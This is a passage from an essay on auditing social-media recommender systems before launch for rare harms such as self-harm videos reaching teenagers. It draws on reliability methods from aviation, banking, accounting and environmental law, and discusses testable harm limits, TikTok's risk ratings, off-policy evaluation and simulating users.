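Aircraft designers face a stricter version of the same problem, because civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

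According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, if testers know nothing else about it. Testers would therefore have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion.

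Neither result rules out testing for the harm in the running example. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour. If a teenager watches 120 videos an hour and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, the failure rate is about 1 in 800 per hour, which they would class as low reliability. Testing becomes impractical if the limit is 1 harmful impression in a billion, or about two a day across the whole group. Reviewers would need to judge about 3 billion recommendations, which would take 25 million hours at 30 seconds each.

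Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. They warn that the time spent deciding whether each output is correct may cancel the gain. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 article looking back at their earlier paper. Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so more of the doubt now concerns the test setup and the method of judging the results. For a recommender, this doubt is about how realistic the test accounts are and how accurately people or software label the videos.

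Aviation regulators responded by adding evidence about how a company designs, checks and documents its software. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in 1993 set no numerical target for software errors, because its drafters had no method they trusted to measure them. The two authors objected that good practice was not proof of a low failure rate. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ past projects, and nothing else is known about it, they estimate the chance of success next time as

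$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

A platform that had launched ten ranking models without a serious problem would have about an 8% chance of a serious problem with the eleventh. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new model is much like the old ones and that someone would have noticed any problems with them.

Process evidence is still useful alongside tests. Later research on self-driving cars developed conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor count earlier evidence from design and verification while guarding against excessive optimism. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that this method can give enough confidence for less demanding safety targets, but does not solve the problem for extreme ones, which would require very strong prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*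 (2020) finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. A limit of 1 in 100,000 recommendations is probably modest enough for an auditor to benefit from the method.

Engineers have also tried to build reliable systems by combining several less reliable programs, hoping they would not all fail at once. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each handled a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

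Platforms rely on layers of protection in much the same way. Suppose the scan at upload misses 1% of self-harm clips and a later filter also misses 1%. If the errors were independent, only 1 self-harm clip in 10,000 would get past both. But coded words that get a clip past the scan may also get it past the filter, and in the worst case 1 in 100 would get past both. An auditor should therefore run the same hard-to-detect clips through both layers and count how many get past both.

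### Banking

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. From 2011, the usual American reference for checking these models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve guidance letter on model risk. US banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC, one of the three agencies involved, also withdrew its own copy of the 2011 text in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

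The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need technical skill, independence and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their objections. They generally validate a model before the bank first uses it. They examine its assumptions and data, compare its outputs with real outcomes and check that the bank will keep monitoring it.

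An auditor could examine a ranking model in the same way, starting by asking why the platform chose to predict likes and viewing time, whether the training data included data from distressed teenagers, and what happens when safety labels are missing. An expert might discover that the platform treats unlabelled videos as safe, which would be useful to know before sampling any recommendations.

Comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes is harder for a platform than for a bank. A bank eventually records whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, whereas a platform records whether a teenager watched a video to the end, but not whether the video was harmful, unless somebody labels it. A bank also loses money when a bad model leads it to approve the wrong loans, while a platform may earn more from a video that keeps a distressed teenager watching. A platform's own validation team would therefore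 need more outside supervision than a bank's.

SR 26-2 is weaker than people who recommend banking as a model may assume. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agents, but its principles apply to other AI models. Similar guidance for platforms would cover an ordinary ranking model but might leave out newer recommenders that generate item codes.

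### Accounting

Under ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard that the first DSA auditors followed, an auditor can offer two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to give a positive opinion, such as that a company complied with a rule. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and usually reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had not complied.

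Limited assurance, in which an auditor states only that nothing has come to their attention, is poorly suited to rare harms. That statement would be accurate even if the test was too small to find any, so parents would learn almost nothing from it. Even reasonable assurance means little unless the auditor also reports the highest harm rate that the tests could not rule out.

Accountants look for material errors, those large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, rather than for every error. This works because accounting errors can all be measured in money, and a small one rarely ruins anybody. The same number of harmful impressions, however, can be much more dangerous when a few children see them all. A platform audit therefore needs a materiality threshold for repeated exposure to the same person as well as one for the overall rate.

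Accountants also test controls. If a company requires a second manager to approve large payments, the auditor checks a sample of payments for that approval. If all 60 payments in a sample have it, the auditor can be 95% confident that the control fails less than about 5% of the time. That failure rate is often acceptable, because most payments would have been correct without the second manager.

The same method can make a rare harm easier to measure. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 videos bound for teenagers' feeds encourages self-harm, and that the platform's filter misses at most 5% of them. Then at most 1 in 100,000 of the original videos would be harmful and get through. An auditor can establish the 5% figure by seeing the filter catch about 60 harmful videos in a row, instead of judging 300,000 recommendations to measure the overall rate directly.

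Choosing the 60 videos is difficult. The platform's collection of known self-harm videos consists largely of ones that its systems or users have already caught, so it will contain few of the coded clips that matter most. The auditor also needs a reliable estimate of how many harmful videos reach the filter. An auditor can confirm a bank balance with the bank, but there is no independent record for checking the platform's count of harmful videos.

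### Environmental law

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive applies to projects such as motorways and large power stations. The developer must describe the reasonable alternatives it studied and explain its choice, and the authority must consult the public before deciding whether to give consent. Neighbours can comment usefully because they know where a motorway will go, and the delay protects them because nobody can build it before the authority decides.

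Comparing alternatives should be easier for a recommender than for a road, because the platform could run them all on the same test accounts. It could compare the old model, the new one, and a version that gives less weight to viewing time. Suppose the new model raised viewing time by 2% and doubled the rate of self-harm videos, while the modified version raised viewing time by 1.5% and left that rate unchanged. A platform that tested only the new model would not have to justify doubling the rate of self-harm videos for an extra half a percentage point of viewing time.

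Public comment is harder to carry over. The Directive gives the public at least 30 days, during which a feed that changes weekly would change about four times. Outsiders also can't judge a ranking model from a description, and publishing detailed test plans would help a company or uploaders evade the tests. Consultation makes more sense for rare and visible decisions, such as opening a feed to younger children, and for the definition of harm that auditors will use.

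### Proposals for approval before launch

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt made the best-known proposal to borrow from medicines in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that lawsuits and criminal law would not cope with complex algorithms, and that the United States needed a specialist agency like the Food and Drug Administration. The agency would set standards, require disclosure, and be able to demand approval before release for the most dangerous algorithms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied the FDA comparison to large general-purpose AI models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended checks throughout a model's development and use, including points where the developer would have to satisfy a regulator before continuing.

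Drug companies don't prove their products safe from rare reactions before approval, as ICH E1 shows, though people often take "an FDA for algorithms" to mean that a company would have to prove its product safe. If regulators copied drug approval without the monitoring that follows it, they would miss rare harms. Tutt's proposal would still make a company wait to release a dangerous enough model until the agency was satisfied, which the DSA does not.

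In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and found that they are organised in very different ways. They concluded that audits were unlikely to make companies accountable unless the institutions around them were carefully designed. This fits the first DSA audits, in which auditors had strong legal rights of access but could still decline to test a feed.

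*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves, from short, time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. A similar scale would help readers of recommender audits, because "audited" can mean anything from reading a policy to testing millions of recommendations. However, the paper concerns companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and a recommender audit would also need a stated limit on the harm rate.

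### Objections

The most serious technical objection is that a recommender keeps changing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a claim about reliability only if they come from the same version of the software, and that frequent updates can make the necessary testing infeasible. If the platform releases a new model every week and each needs 2,500 hours of review, it would have to employ more than 60 full-time reviewers.

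A platform could reduce the work of repeated audits by fully auditing one fixed version and then testing only what later changes might affect. Regulators of medical software already approve some planned changes in advance. But small changes are not always safe. Littlewood and Strigini note that strengthening one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to another, and that a software fix can introduce a new fault. Similarly, a stricter filter for one kind of sad video could free space in the feed for another kind that the filter doesn't recognise. Frequent updates are therefore a good reason not to require a full audit of every update, but a weak reason not to audit a new ranking model.

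Critics also argue that nobody agrees on what counts as failure. Drug trials count defined medical events and car tests count crashes, but experts may disagree about whether a video about grief helps or harms a lonely teenager. Car regulators have had this problem too. Late in the negotiations on the UN rules, one participant proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The negotiators postponed the question and adopted the rules anyway. An auditor can likewise begin with videos that plainly encourage self-harm and report them separately from the disputed ones. This would leave out many harmful sequences at first, and a company might be tempted never to add them.

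Cost is a stronger objection for small companies, because the number of recommendations needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 hardly depends on how many users a platform has. At the same rate of harm, a platform with 10,000 teenage accounts would deliver 20 harmful impressions a day and one with 10 million would deliver 20,000, but both would need the same 2,500 hours of review. Regulators can set thresholds by size, as the DSA does at 45 million users, or let small companies share test accounts and collections of labelled videos. Size is an imperfect guide to risk, because a small app for teenagers with eating disorders could be riskier than a large shop.

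Finally, a company may need to release a safety fix quickly. If a new filter would halve the harm in the running example, waiting 30 days for approval would allow 300,000 harmful impressions that the filter would have prevented. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a similar dilemma. Releasing self-driving cars while they are still imperfect might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but an early crash could turn the public against them.

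SR 26-2 suggests a workable exception to auditing before deployment. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, if it takes account of the model's limitations, tells the people concerned and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A platform could similarly be allowed to release changes that only remove or demote harmful material and have the auditor check them afterwards. The exception would not cover a new ranking model that also included a better filter, because companies would then soon describe most launches as safety fixes.

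### What carries over

| Method | Does it carry over? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger tests for known, serious harms (medicines) | Yes | Self-harm videos are a known risk of existing feeds |
| Comparison with the existing product (medicines) | Yes | The auditor can send identical requests to both models |
| Comparison of alternatives (environmental law) | Yes | The platform can run several versions on the same test accounts |
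| Critical review by experts before first use (banking) | With changes | The experts need independence from the platform, which may profit from harmful videos |
| Long tests without a failure (cars) | With changes | Recommendations are cheap to produce but expensive to judge, and limits near 1 in a billion remain out of reach |
| Safety case and stated operating conditions (cars) | With changes | Needs a numerical limit, and a tested feed to fall back on |
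| Tests of controls (accounting) | With changes | The sample must include coded clips, and the auditor must test layers of filters together |
| Materiality (accounting) | With changes | Needs a separate threshold for repeated exposure of the same account |
| Public comment (environmental law) | With changes | Suits major launches and definitions of harm, not weekly updates |
| Trial phases with human volunteers (medicines) | No, for children's feeds | Children have not agreed to take part, and test accounts can replace them before launch |
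| One approval for a fixed product (medicines) | No | The model, the videos and the users keep changing |
| Good development practice in place of a measured failure rate (aviation) | No | For limits near 1 in 100,000, an auditor can measure the rate |

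## Turning an impact assessment into limits that can be tested

An impact assessment is a documented study, made before a decision, of whom a system could harm, how, how badly and how often. Platforms tend to organise these studies around risks too broad for any test to confirm or rule out, such as "minors' mental health". To pass or fail a ranking model, an auditor needs a numerical limit on how often the model may recommend a particular kind of video to a particular group of users.

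### From a broad risk to a scenario

The risk-scenario method that Meßmer and Degeling proposed in 2023 has four stages. Auditors plan the audit, define scenarios, measure what happens on the platform in those scenarios, and write up the results in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Planning includes choosing which of the platform's recommenders to test.

A harm scenario in this method names the people affected, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and any wider effect on society. Meßmer and Degeling base an example on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok. In it, a user in their early 20s is going through a personal crisis, and the "For You" feed shows them too many videos that describe or show self-harm. The wider effect would be a worsening mental health crisis among young adults.

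An auditor could build a test account to match that user. But "excessive" has no number attached, so the auditor and the platform could look at the same feed, count four self-harm videos and disagree about the result. A pass-or-fail test also needs a written definition of the content, a unit, a limit and a decision rule. For the new ranking model in the running example, the full specification might look like this:

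| Step | Running example |
|---|---|
| Broad risk | Harm to minors' mental health |
| Affected group | Users aged 13 to 17, with separate results for those who often watch sad videos |
| Pathway to harm | A teenager lingers on sad videos, and the ranking model moves self-harm videos up their feed |
| Content definition | A video that presents self-harm as desirable, urges viewers to try it or teaches a method, including in coded words |
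| Unit | Impressions, and accounts over seven days |
| Severity | High priority, because the injury may be irreversible |
| Overall limit | At most 1 impression in 100,000 is harmful |
| Repeat-exposure limit | At most 1 account in 10,000 receives five or more harmful videos in a week |
| Decision rule | The model passes only if the test rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above either limit |

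### Who should supply the scenarios

Meßmer and Degeling want affected groups, ordinary users, civil society organisations and researchers to take part in every audit, whoever runs it. Platform staff can also help because they know how a feature works and may already have studied its risks, but Meßmer and Degeling advise outside auditors to think carefully before involving them, to protect the audit's independence. A platform that chose the scenarios could leave out those it expected to fail, so the auditor should decide the final list.

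Users can describe things that an expert wouldn't think to test. A 15-year-old may know which emoji currently stands for self-harm, or may have noticed that sad videos return a day after they tap "not interested". *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) tested this kind of participation in three workshops with 21 people. The participants compared a keyword-based search engine with a neural one, and linked features of the rankings to social harms that standard accuracy measures don't cover.

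Participants who had come to trust the neural system also examined it less critically, and so missed manipulations that the researchers had deliberately made to one ranking. The participants were adults recruited at a university who searched a copy of Wikipedia, so the study is only indirect evidence about teenagers and video feeds. Still, it suggests that users are better at proposing scenarios than at certifying that a feed is safe. An auditor also shouldn't ask distressed teenagers to look through self-harm videos. People who have recovered, youth workers and clinicians can describe such a feed without anyone having to watch it again.

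This process will produce more scenarios than anyone can test. Meßmer and Degeling rank scenarios only as high or normal priority, according to how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible, what remedies exist and whether the platform already has safeguards. They reject multiplying probability scores by severity scores, as many risk assessors do, and call it "borderline cynical" to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem. In their ranking, a young person poisoned by a fake medicine is a high-priority case even if few people ever take it. Advertisements that make healthy users feel insecure about their bodies are normal priority, unless the platform specialises in something like fashion.

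That ranking is good enough for choosing what to test first, but it doesn't provide a limit. Setting a limit doesn't require anyone to quantify suffering, because the auditor counts videos.

### Choosing the definition and the unit

The definition of harmful content has to settle borderline cases in advance. For example, a survivor may make a video describing how she hurt herself in order to explain how she stopped. Under the definition in the table, the video counts as harmful if it teaches a method, whatever her intention, and not otherwise. A different definition could draw the line elsewhere, as long as two reviewers who apply the same text usually reach the same answer and the auditor has decided who settles the remaining disagreements.

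The unit of measurement is also open to choice. In its *Call for evidence* (2026) for a report on content harmful to children, Ofcom said that the "incidence" of such content includes its quantity, prevalence or presence. A platform could therefore report that it hosts 5,000 self-harm videos, that 1 in 100,000 views is of such a video, or that some exist. Of these measures, only the share of views reflects what the ranking model does.

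To test for repeated exposure, the auditor has to count exposures per account over a set period. If the threshold is five self-harm videos in a week, counting by calendar week would miss a teenager who sees three on Sunday and three more on Monday, so the count should cover any seven consecutive days. The auditor must also fix the length of the test, because an account monitored for three months has more chances to reach the threshold than one monitored for a week.

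The repeat-exposure limit allows 1,000 of the platform's 10 million teenage accounts to receive five or more harmful videos in a week. If all 1,000 belonged to a group of 500,000 distressed teenagers, the rate within that group would be 1 in 500. An auditor who wants to protect that group has to set a separate limit for it.

### Why one limit is not enough

The teenagers in the running example see 14 billion videos a week, so the overall limit allows 140,000 harmful impressions. A model can stay well below that and still break the repeat-exposure limit. Here are three possible models, with their true rates:

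| Harmful impressions in a week | Overall rate | Accounts that receive five or more | Overall limit | Repeat-exposure limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000, with ten going to each of 7,000 accounts | 1 in 200,000 | 7 in 10,000 | Pass | Fail |
| 280,000, falling evenly on all accounts | 1 in 50,000 | Practically none | Fail | Pass |
| 20,000, with 40 going to each of 500 accounts | 1 in 700,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Pass | Pass |

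The model in the top row has half the harmful impressions that the overall limit allows but seven times the permitted number of heavily exposed accounts. About 5,000 harmful impressions a week would be enough to break the repeat-exposure limit if 1,001 accounts received five each. That is an overall rate of about 1 in 2.8 million, and a model with that rate would easily pass a test of the overall limit.

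The repeat-exposure limit can't replace the overall one either. If harmful videos were spread evenly across all accounts, 1 account in 10,000 would receive five in a week only when about 1 impression in 3,150 was harmful, which is more than thirty times the overall limit.

The bottom row is more troubling, because the model passes both tests even though 500 teenagers each see 40 self-harm videos a week. An account that receives 40 counts the same as one that receives five. The auditor could add a stricter limit for accounts that receive 20 or more, and should at least report the highest exposure found.

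### Fixing the decision rule

Suppose reviewers judge 300,000 recommendations and find one that is harmful. The observed rate, 1 in 300,000, is well within the overall limit, but the count could be low by luck. The upper bound, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, is about 1 in 63,000 even if the recommendations were all independent. Under the rule in the table, the model has neither passed nor clearly failed, and the platform would have to wait for a larger test.

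This rule puts the burden of proof on the platform. If the auditor instead had to prove that the model exceeds the limit, a platform would benefit from a small test, because a small test seldom provides that proof.

The auditor should write down the rule, including what happens after a failure, before anyone sees the results. A model just over the limit has about a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the platform could take the test ten times and keep the best result, that chance would rise to about 40%. The auditor should also decide in advance how to treat disputed videos, because once it is known that a single video decides the outcome, the platform has a strong interest in calling it awareness-raising.

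### Who may set the limits

An auditor could already use both limits in the running example as materiality thresholds under the EU's audit rules. But an auditor paid by the platform may choose lenient thresholds, and two auditors may choose different thresholds for similar feeds.

Platforms can set numerical limits when they want to. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the risk reports of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits. The documents indicate that TikTok's leadership would accept new screen-time tools only if they reduced time on the app by no more than 5%. Among users aged 13 to 17, the heaviest tenth spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok, so a 5% reduction for someone at that level would be about 12 minutes. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' case, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full opportunity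 to answer. Even so, although this limit protected the time users spent on the app, TikTok apparently gave its product teams the parts of a testable limit: a figure, a way to measure it and a consequence for exceeding it.

A regulator is the better choice to set limits on plainly harmful content, because it can consult the public and apply the same limit to competing platforms. The case for a regulator is weaker for lawful videos that do harm through repetition, because a government that decides how many sad videos a feed may contain is regulating lawful expression, and a later government could extend the practice to political videos. A platform could instead publish its own limits on repetition after consulting users and experts, and the auditor could test against them and criticise any that seem too loose.

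The limit on the rate of harmful outputs has to be above zero, even though any such limit is hard to defend to a parent. No sample can establish that a rate is zero, so no audit could show that a model met a limit of zero. The limit governs only whether the model may launch, and the platform must still take down a harmful video once someone has found it.

### Absolute limits and "no worse than the current system"

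A platform may prefer to show that its new model is no worse than the current one, which removes the need to agree on how much harm is tolerable.

No finite test can show that two versions have exactly the same harm rate, so a comparison between them needs a margin, such as "at most 5% worse". If the platform compared each weekly release with the one before, and each was 5% worse, the harm rate would be more than 12 times as high after a year. The auditor can prevent this by comparing every release with the same audited version. A relative test still allows whatever harm that version causes, and it can't be used for a new product, which has no earlier version.

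Absolute limits can block a new model that is safer than the current one. Suppose the current model's rate is 1 in 50,000 and the new model's is 1 in 70,000. The new model fails the overall limit, but blocking it would leave teenagers with 40,000 harmful impressions a day instead of about 29,000. The absolute limits should therefore apply to the current model as well. If it breaks them, the platform could release a clearly safer replacement, with a deadline for meeting the limits in full.

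### The cost of removing helpful videos

The easiest way to meet a limit on self-harm videos is to remove anything that mentions self-harm, including videos about recovery. According to Grover and Wang, who headed product teams at TikTok, the company doesn't do this because experts told it that shutting out people who talk about difficult experiences can increase isolation and stigma, and that seeing how others cope can help, especially for teenagers. TikTok says it removes videos that promote self-injury and keeps recovery videos, but limits how often it recommends them.

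The numbers can become lopsided because helpful videos are likely to be much more common than harmful ones. Suppose the feed delivers 40,000 harmful impressions a day and 2 million impressions of recovery videos. A mild filter stops 60% of the harmful impressions and mistakenly blocks 1% of the recovery ones. A strict filter stops 75% and blocks 5%. Both would bring the feed within the overall limit:

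| Filter | Harmful impressions left per day | Recovery impressions lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 0 |
| Mild | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Strict | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Moving from the mild filter to the strict one prevents another 6,000 harmful impressions but also blocks 80,000 helpful ones. The strict filter might still be the better choice, since one video that teaches a method may do more damage than many recovery videos can undo. But a platform that reports only the harm rate hides this tradeoff.

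An auditor can make the loss of helpful videos visible by treating it as a harm scenario too. Meßmer and Degeling suggest a scenario in which the platform shadow-bans activists who post encouraging videos about mental health or body image, meaning it quietly stops showing their posts to others. The matching limit might require the new model to show at least 95% as many recovery videos as the current one. Without such a limit, the platform could pass the audit by hiding these activists' videos.

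### TikTok's risk ratings

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment under the DSA is far from stating a testable limit. Isola examined its treatment of "Online Engagement Risks", a category that covers extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely, which gives a medium-high risk before mitigation and a medium risk after it.

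TikTok accepts that recommendations based on a user's past interests may narrow what they see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video is within the rules. Its main remedy is dispersion. According to Grover and Wang, the system looks for repeated themes, such as sadness or extreme dieting, among the videos it could recommend, and replaces some of those videos with ones on other subjects. TikTok also relies on keyword filters, screen-time tools, parental controls and protective default settings for teenagers.

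To support the medium rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed. According to Chapman and Steinberg, it reported removing 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy after user reports, over nine months, and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola is right that removals are not evidence about dispersion, which deals with permitted videos. But the rating also covers dangerous challenges, for which removals are relevant but ambiguous, because a higher figure could mean better detection or more harmful uploads.

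The evidence on user controls has a similar weakness. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. This counts how many people used the tool, and Chapman and Steinberg point out that it doesn't show whether the tool worked.

The rating is also too coarse. TikTok gives one set of ratings for the whole category, covering adults and minors together, so screen time could fall while repetition got worse and the overall risk might stay at medium. TikTok's tolerance for repetition isn't fixed. Isola quotes the company as saying it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Adjusting to new evidence is reasonable, but an auditor has to know which tolerance applied on the day of the test.

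ECNL (2026), a civil society organisation, found the same problem in another part of the assessment, where TikTok rates the remaining risk to fundamental rights as medium without explaining how it reached that rating. According to Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young Peoples Mental Health* (2025), TikTok was still waiting in May 2025 for an outside provider to finish a separate study of children's rights, seven years after the app's international launch.

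TikTok could replace the rating with a limit an auditor can test, such as a promise that at most 1% of accounts of users aged 13 to 17 will receive five or more videos about sadness in any 50 consecutive recommendations. The auditor would run the same test accounts with dispersion on and off. If dispersion cut the share of accounts receiving that many sad videos from 4% to 0.5%, TikTok would have good evidence that its main safeguard works. If the share fell only to 3.8%, the Commission's preliminary view that dispersion is ineffective would look sound.

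### What published exposure rates suggest

To set realistic limits, a regulator needs to know how much harmful content children see now. The published figures are only a rough guide. Meta's upper bound for some rare violations, 4 views in 10,000, is 40 times the overall limit in the running example, so a platform that published nothing more precise couldn't show that it met that limit. The TikTok figures above count removals and users of a tool, so they don't give an exposure rate.

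When Ofcom asked children aged 11 to 17 before the UK's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025, 70% said they had encountered harmful content, according to MLex's *Large share of UK teens saw harmful content online* (2025). The later figure was 73% over a four-week period, according to Windows Report's *UK's Ofcom Warns TikTok & YouTube are "Still Not Safe Enough" for Kids*. This small rise doesn't show that exposure got worse, since in October 2026 Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children exposed during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

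Children come across harmful content much more often in feeds than in searches. Our Safer Schools (2026), a British safeguarding service, cites Ofcom research in which 35% of 11 to 17-year-olds came across harmful content while scrolling and 1% while searching for it. Exposure to content about suicide and self-harm stayed level or rose, although the law treats both as among the most serious categories.

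A chart by the Lisbon Council, a think tank, breaks down Ofcom's figures by service. TikTok's rose by 9 percentage points to 53%, while Facebook's fell from 38% to 31%. An app that children use for longer has more chances to show them something harmful, so these percentages don't show which feed is the most dangerous per video.

A child who watched 200 videos a day would see 5,600 in four weeks. If all children were equally likely to be shown harmful videos, roughly 1 in 4,300 videos would have to be harmful for 73% of children to see at least one. That rate covers every kind of harmful content, including bullying, and the true rate would be higher if some children saw far more harmful videos than others. A limit of 1 in 100,000 for encouragement of self-harm alone is therefore strict but not obviously unachievable.

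The headline figures from Ofcom and Meta don't measure how many children receive five or more self-harm videos in a week, so the repeat-exposure limit has no comparable public benchmark. The platform's logs are a better source. Before anyone sets the limits, reviewers could label a sample of what the current model shows to teenagers, and the auditor could use it to calculate both rates. If those rates suggest the limits would be difficult to meet, that is a reason to adjust the timetable rather than the limits. For example, if 5,000 accounts a week already received five or more self-harm videos, the regulator could keep the limit at 1,000 and give the platform six months to reach it.

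## Producing recommendations to test before launch

An auditor needs impressions to count to check a limit of 1 harmful impression in 100,000, and a ranking model that nobody has used hasn't produced any. The platform can obtain them by replaying recorded sessions, simulating users, running test accounts on a private copy of the app, running the new model beside the old one without showing users its recommendations, or releasing the new model to a small share of real users.

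These methods differ most in how they handle feedback. Within one account, feedback works quickly. For example, when a teenager lingers on a sad video, the next few videos are sadder. Across the platform it works more slowly, as the company retrains the model on what millions of people watch and, when a clip holds one audience's attention, shows it to a larger one. A test that leaves out both kinds of feedback can pass a model that becomes dangerous after a week of use.

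### Replaying recorded sessions

In a replay, the platform sends recorded requests to the new model. It stores the videos the model returns for reviewers to label, without showing them to teenagers. The platform has to restore each user's history, the available videos and their safety labels as they stood at the time of the request. If it has since deleted a self-harm clip, the new model can't return that clip, and the measured harm rate will be too low.

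Replay is harder when the harm depends on the viewer's reaction, for example when the auditor wants to know how many teenagers would report a video as upsetting. Nobody has reacted to the new model's choices, so the auditor has to work from reactions to the old model's. The usual method is inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that the old model would show a given video:

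$$\hat H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(v_i\mid u_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v_i\mid u_i)}\,h_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded impressions, $\pi(v_i\mid u_i)$ is the probability that a model shows video $v_i$ to user $u_i$, and $h_i$ is 1 if the impression was harmful and 0 if not. If the old model showed a clip 2% of the time and the new one would show it 6% of the time, each recorded showing counts three times. The estimate is right on average, because the old probability cancels out:

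$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{old}}(v\mid u)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(v\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v\mid u)}\,h(u,v)=\sum_v \pi_{\text{new}}(v\mid u)\,h(u,v)$$

A single estimate can still be far from the true rate. Suppose the old model showed a harmful clip with probability 0.001 and the new model would always show it, so the new model's true harm rate is 100%. Each recorded showing gets a weight of 1,000. In 1,000 recorded requests, the old model would have shown the clip once on average. But there is a 37% chance that it never showed the clip, which gives an estimated harm rate of 0%. There is also a 26% chance that it showed the clip at least twice, which gives an estimate of 200% or more.

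*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case from advertising, with about a million items to choose from. Some items that the old system had tried only once happened to get a click, and the method estimated their click rate at 10,000%. Engineers can cap the weights to avoid such results. But a cap of 100 would reduce the harmful clip above to a tenth of its proper weight, and an audit for rare harm must not underestimate that harm.

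If the old model never showed a video, the method has no impression to weight and can't assess that video. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that the estimate then comes out too low, because anything the old system never showed counts as zero. Large platforms often rank deterministically, always producing the same list for the same request, so even with three videos, users see only one of the six possible orders.

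Tanaka and colleagues propose replacing the probability that the system shows an item with the probability that the user clicks it. This removes much of the bias if users had some chance of clicking the item under the old system, but they had no chance of clicking the coded clip that the old model ranked 900th. *Inverse Propensity Score based offline estimator for deterministic ranking lists* (2022) reports that estimates from another adaptation, based on how likely users are to look at each position, correlated strongly with live results apart from a constant bias. That would be good enough for choosing the better of two models, but not for testing one against a fixed limit.

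Showing users random items would solve the problem in theory, but *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) points out that users are unlikely to tolerate it. On a children's feed, it would also mean showing some teenagers self-harm videos to collect data. When reviewers can recognise the harm from the video alone, the auditor should skip the weighting and label the videos the new model recommends.

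Even then, a replay can't show how a session would have continued after the new model's first different recommendation. If the new model would have opened with a different video, nobody knows what the teenager would have done next, and the rest of the recording comes from a session that wouldn't have happened.

### Simulating users

A simulated user is a program that decides whether to watch, skip or like each video. The platform connects thousands of simulated users to the new model and updates their profiles after every decision, so feedback can build up over months of simulated viewing. The platform has to provide access to the model, videos in a form the program can interpret, and real viewing records for comparison. Many recent simulators use a language model told to act as a person with a given age, history and set of tastes.

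Language models are still poor at predicting what a particular person will do. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three months of records from 200 Kuaishou users to test 11 language models on 6,000 prediction tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 45 out of 100, while people who tried a sample of the tasks averaged 56. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

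The kinds of error matter more to an auditor than the score. Real users responded positively, such as with a like, less than 10% of the time, and the simulators overestimated engagement by 40–60%. They also made people too similar. A real person's own behaviour varied about 0.29 times as much as behaviour varied between people, but for simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87. An auditor looking for 1,000 heavily exposed accounts among 10 million can't find them in a simulated population of average people. The researchers had also removed harmful interactions from the data and didn't test what happens when the feed responds to the simulated user, so even a perfect score would have revealed little about a distressed teenager.

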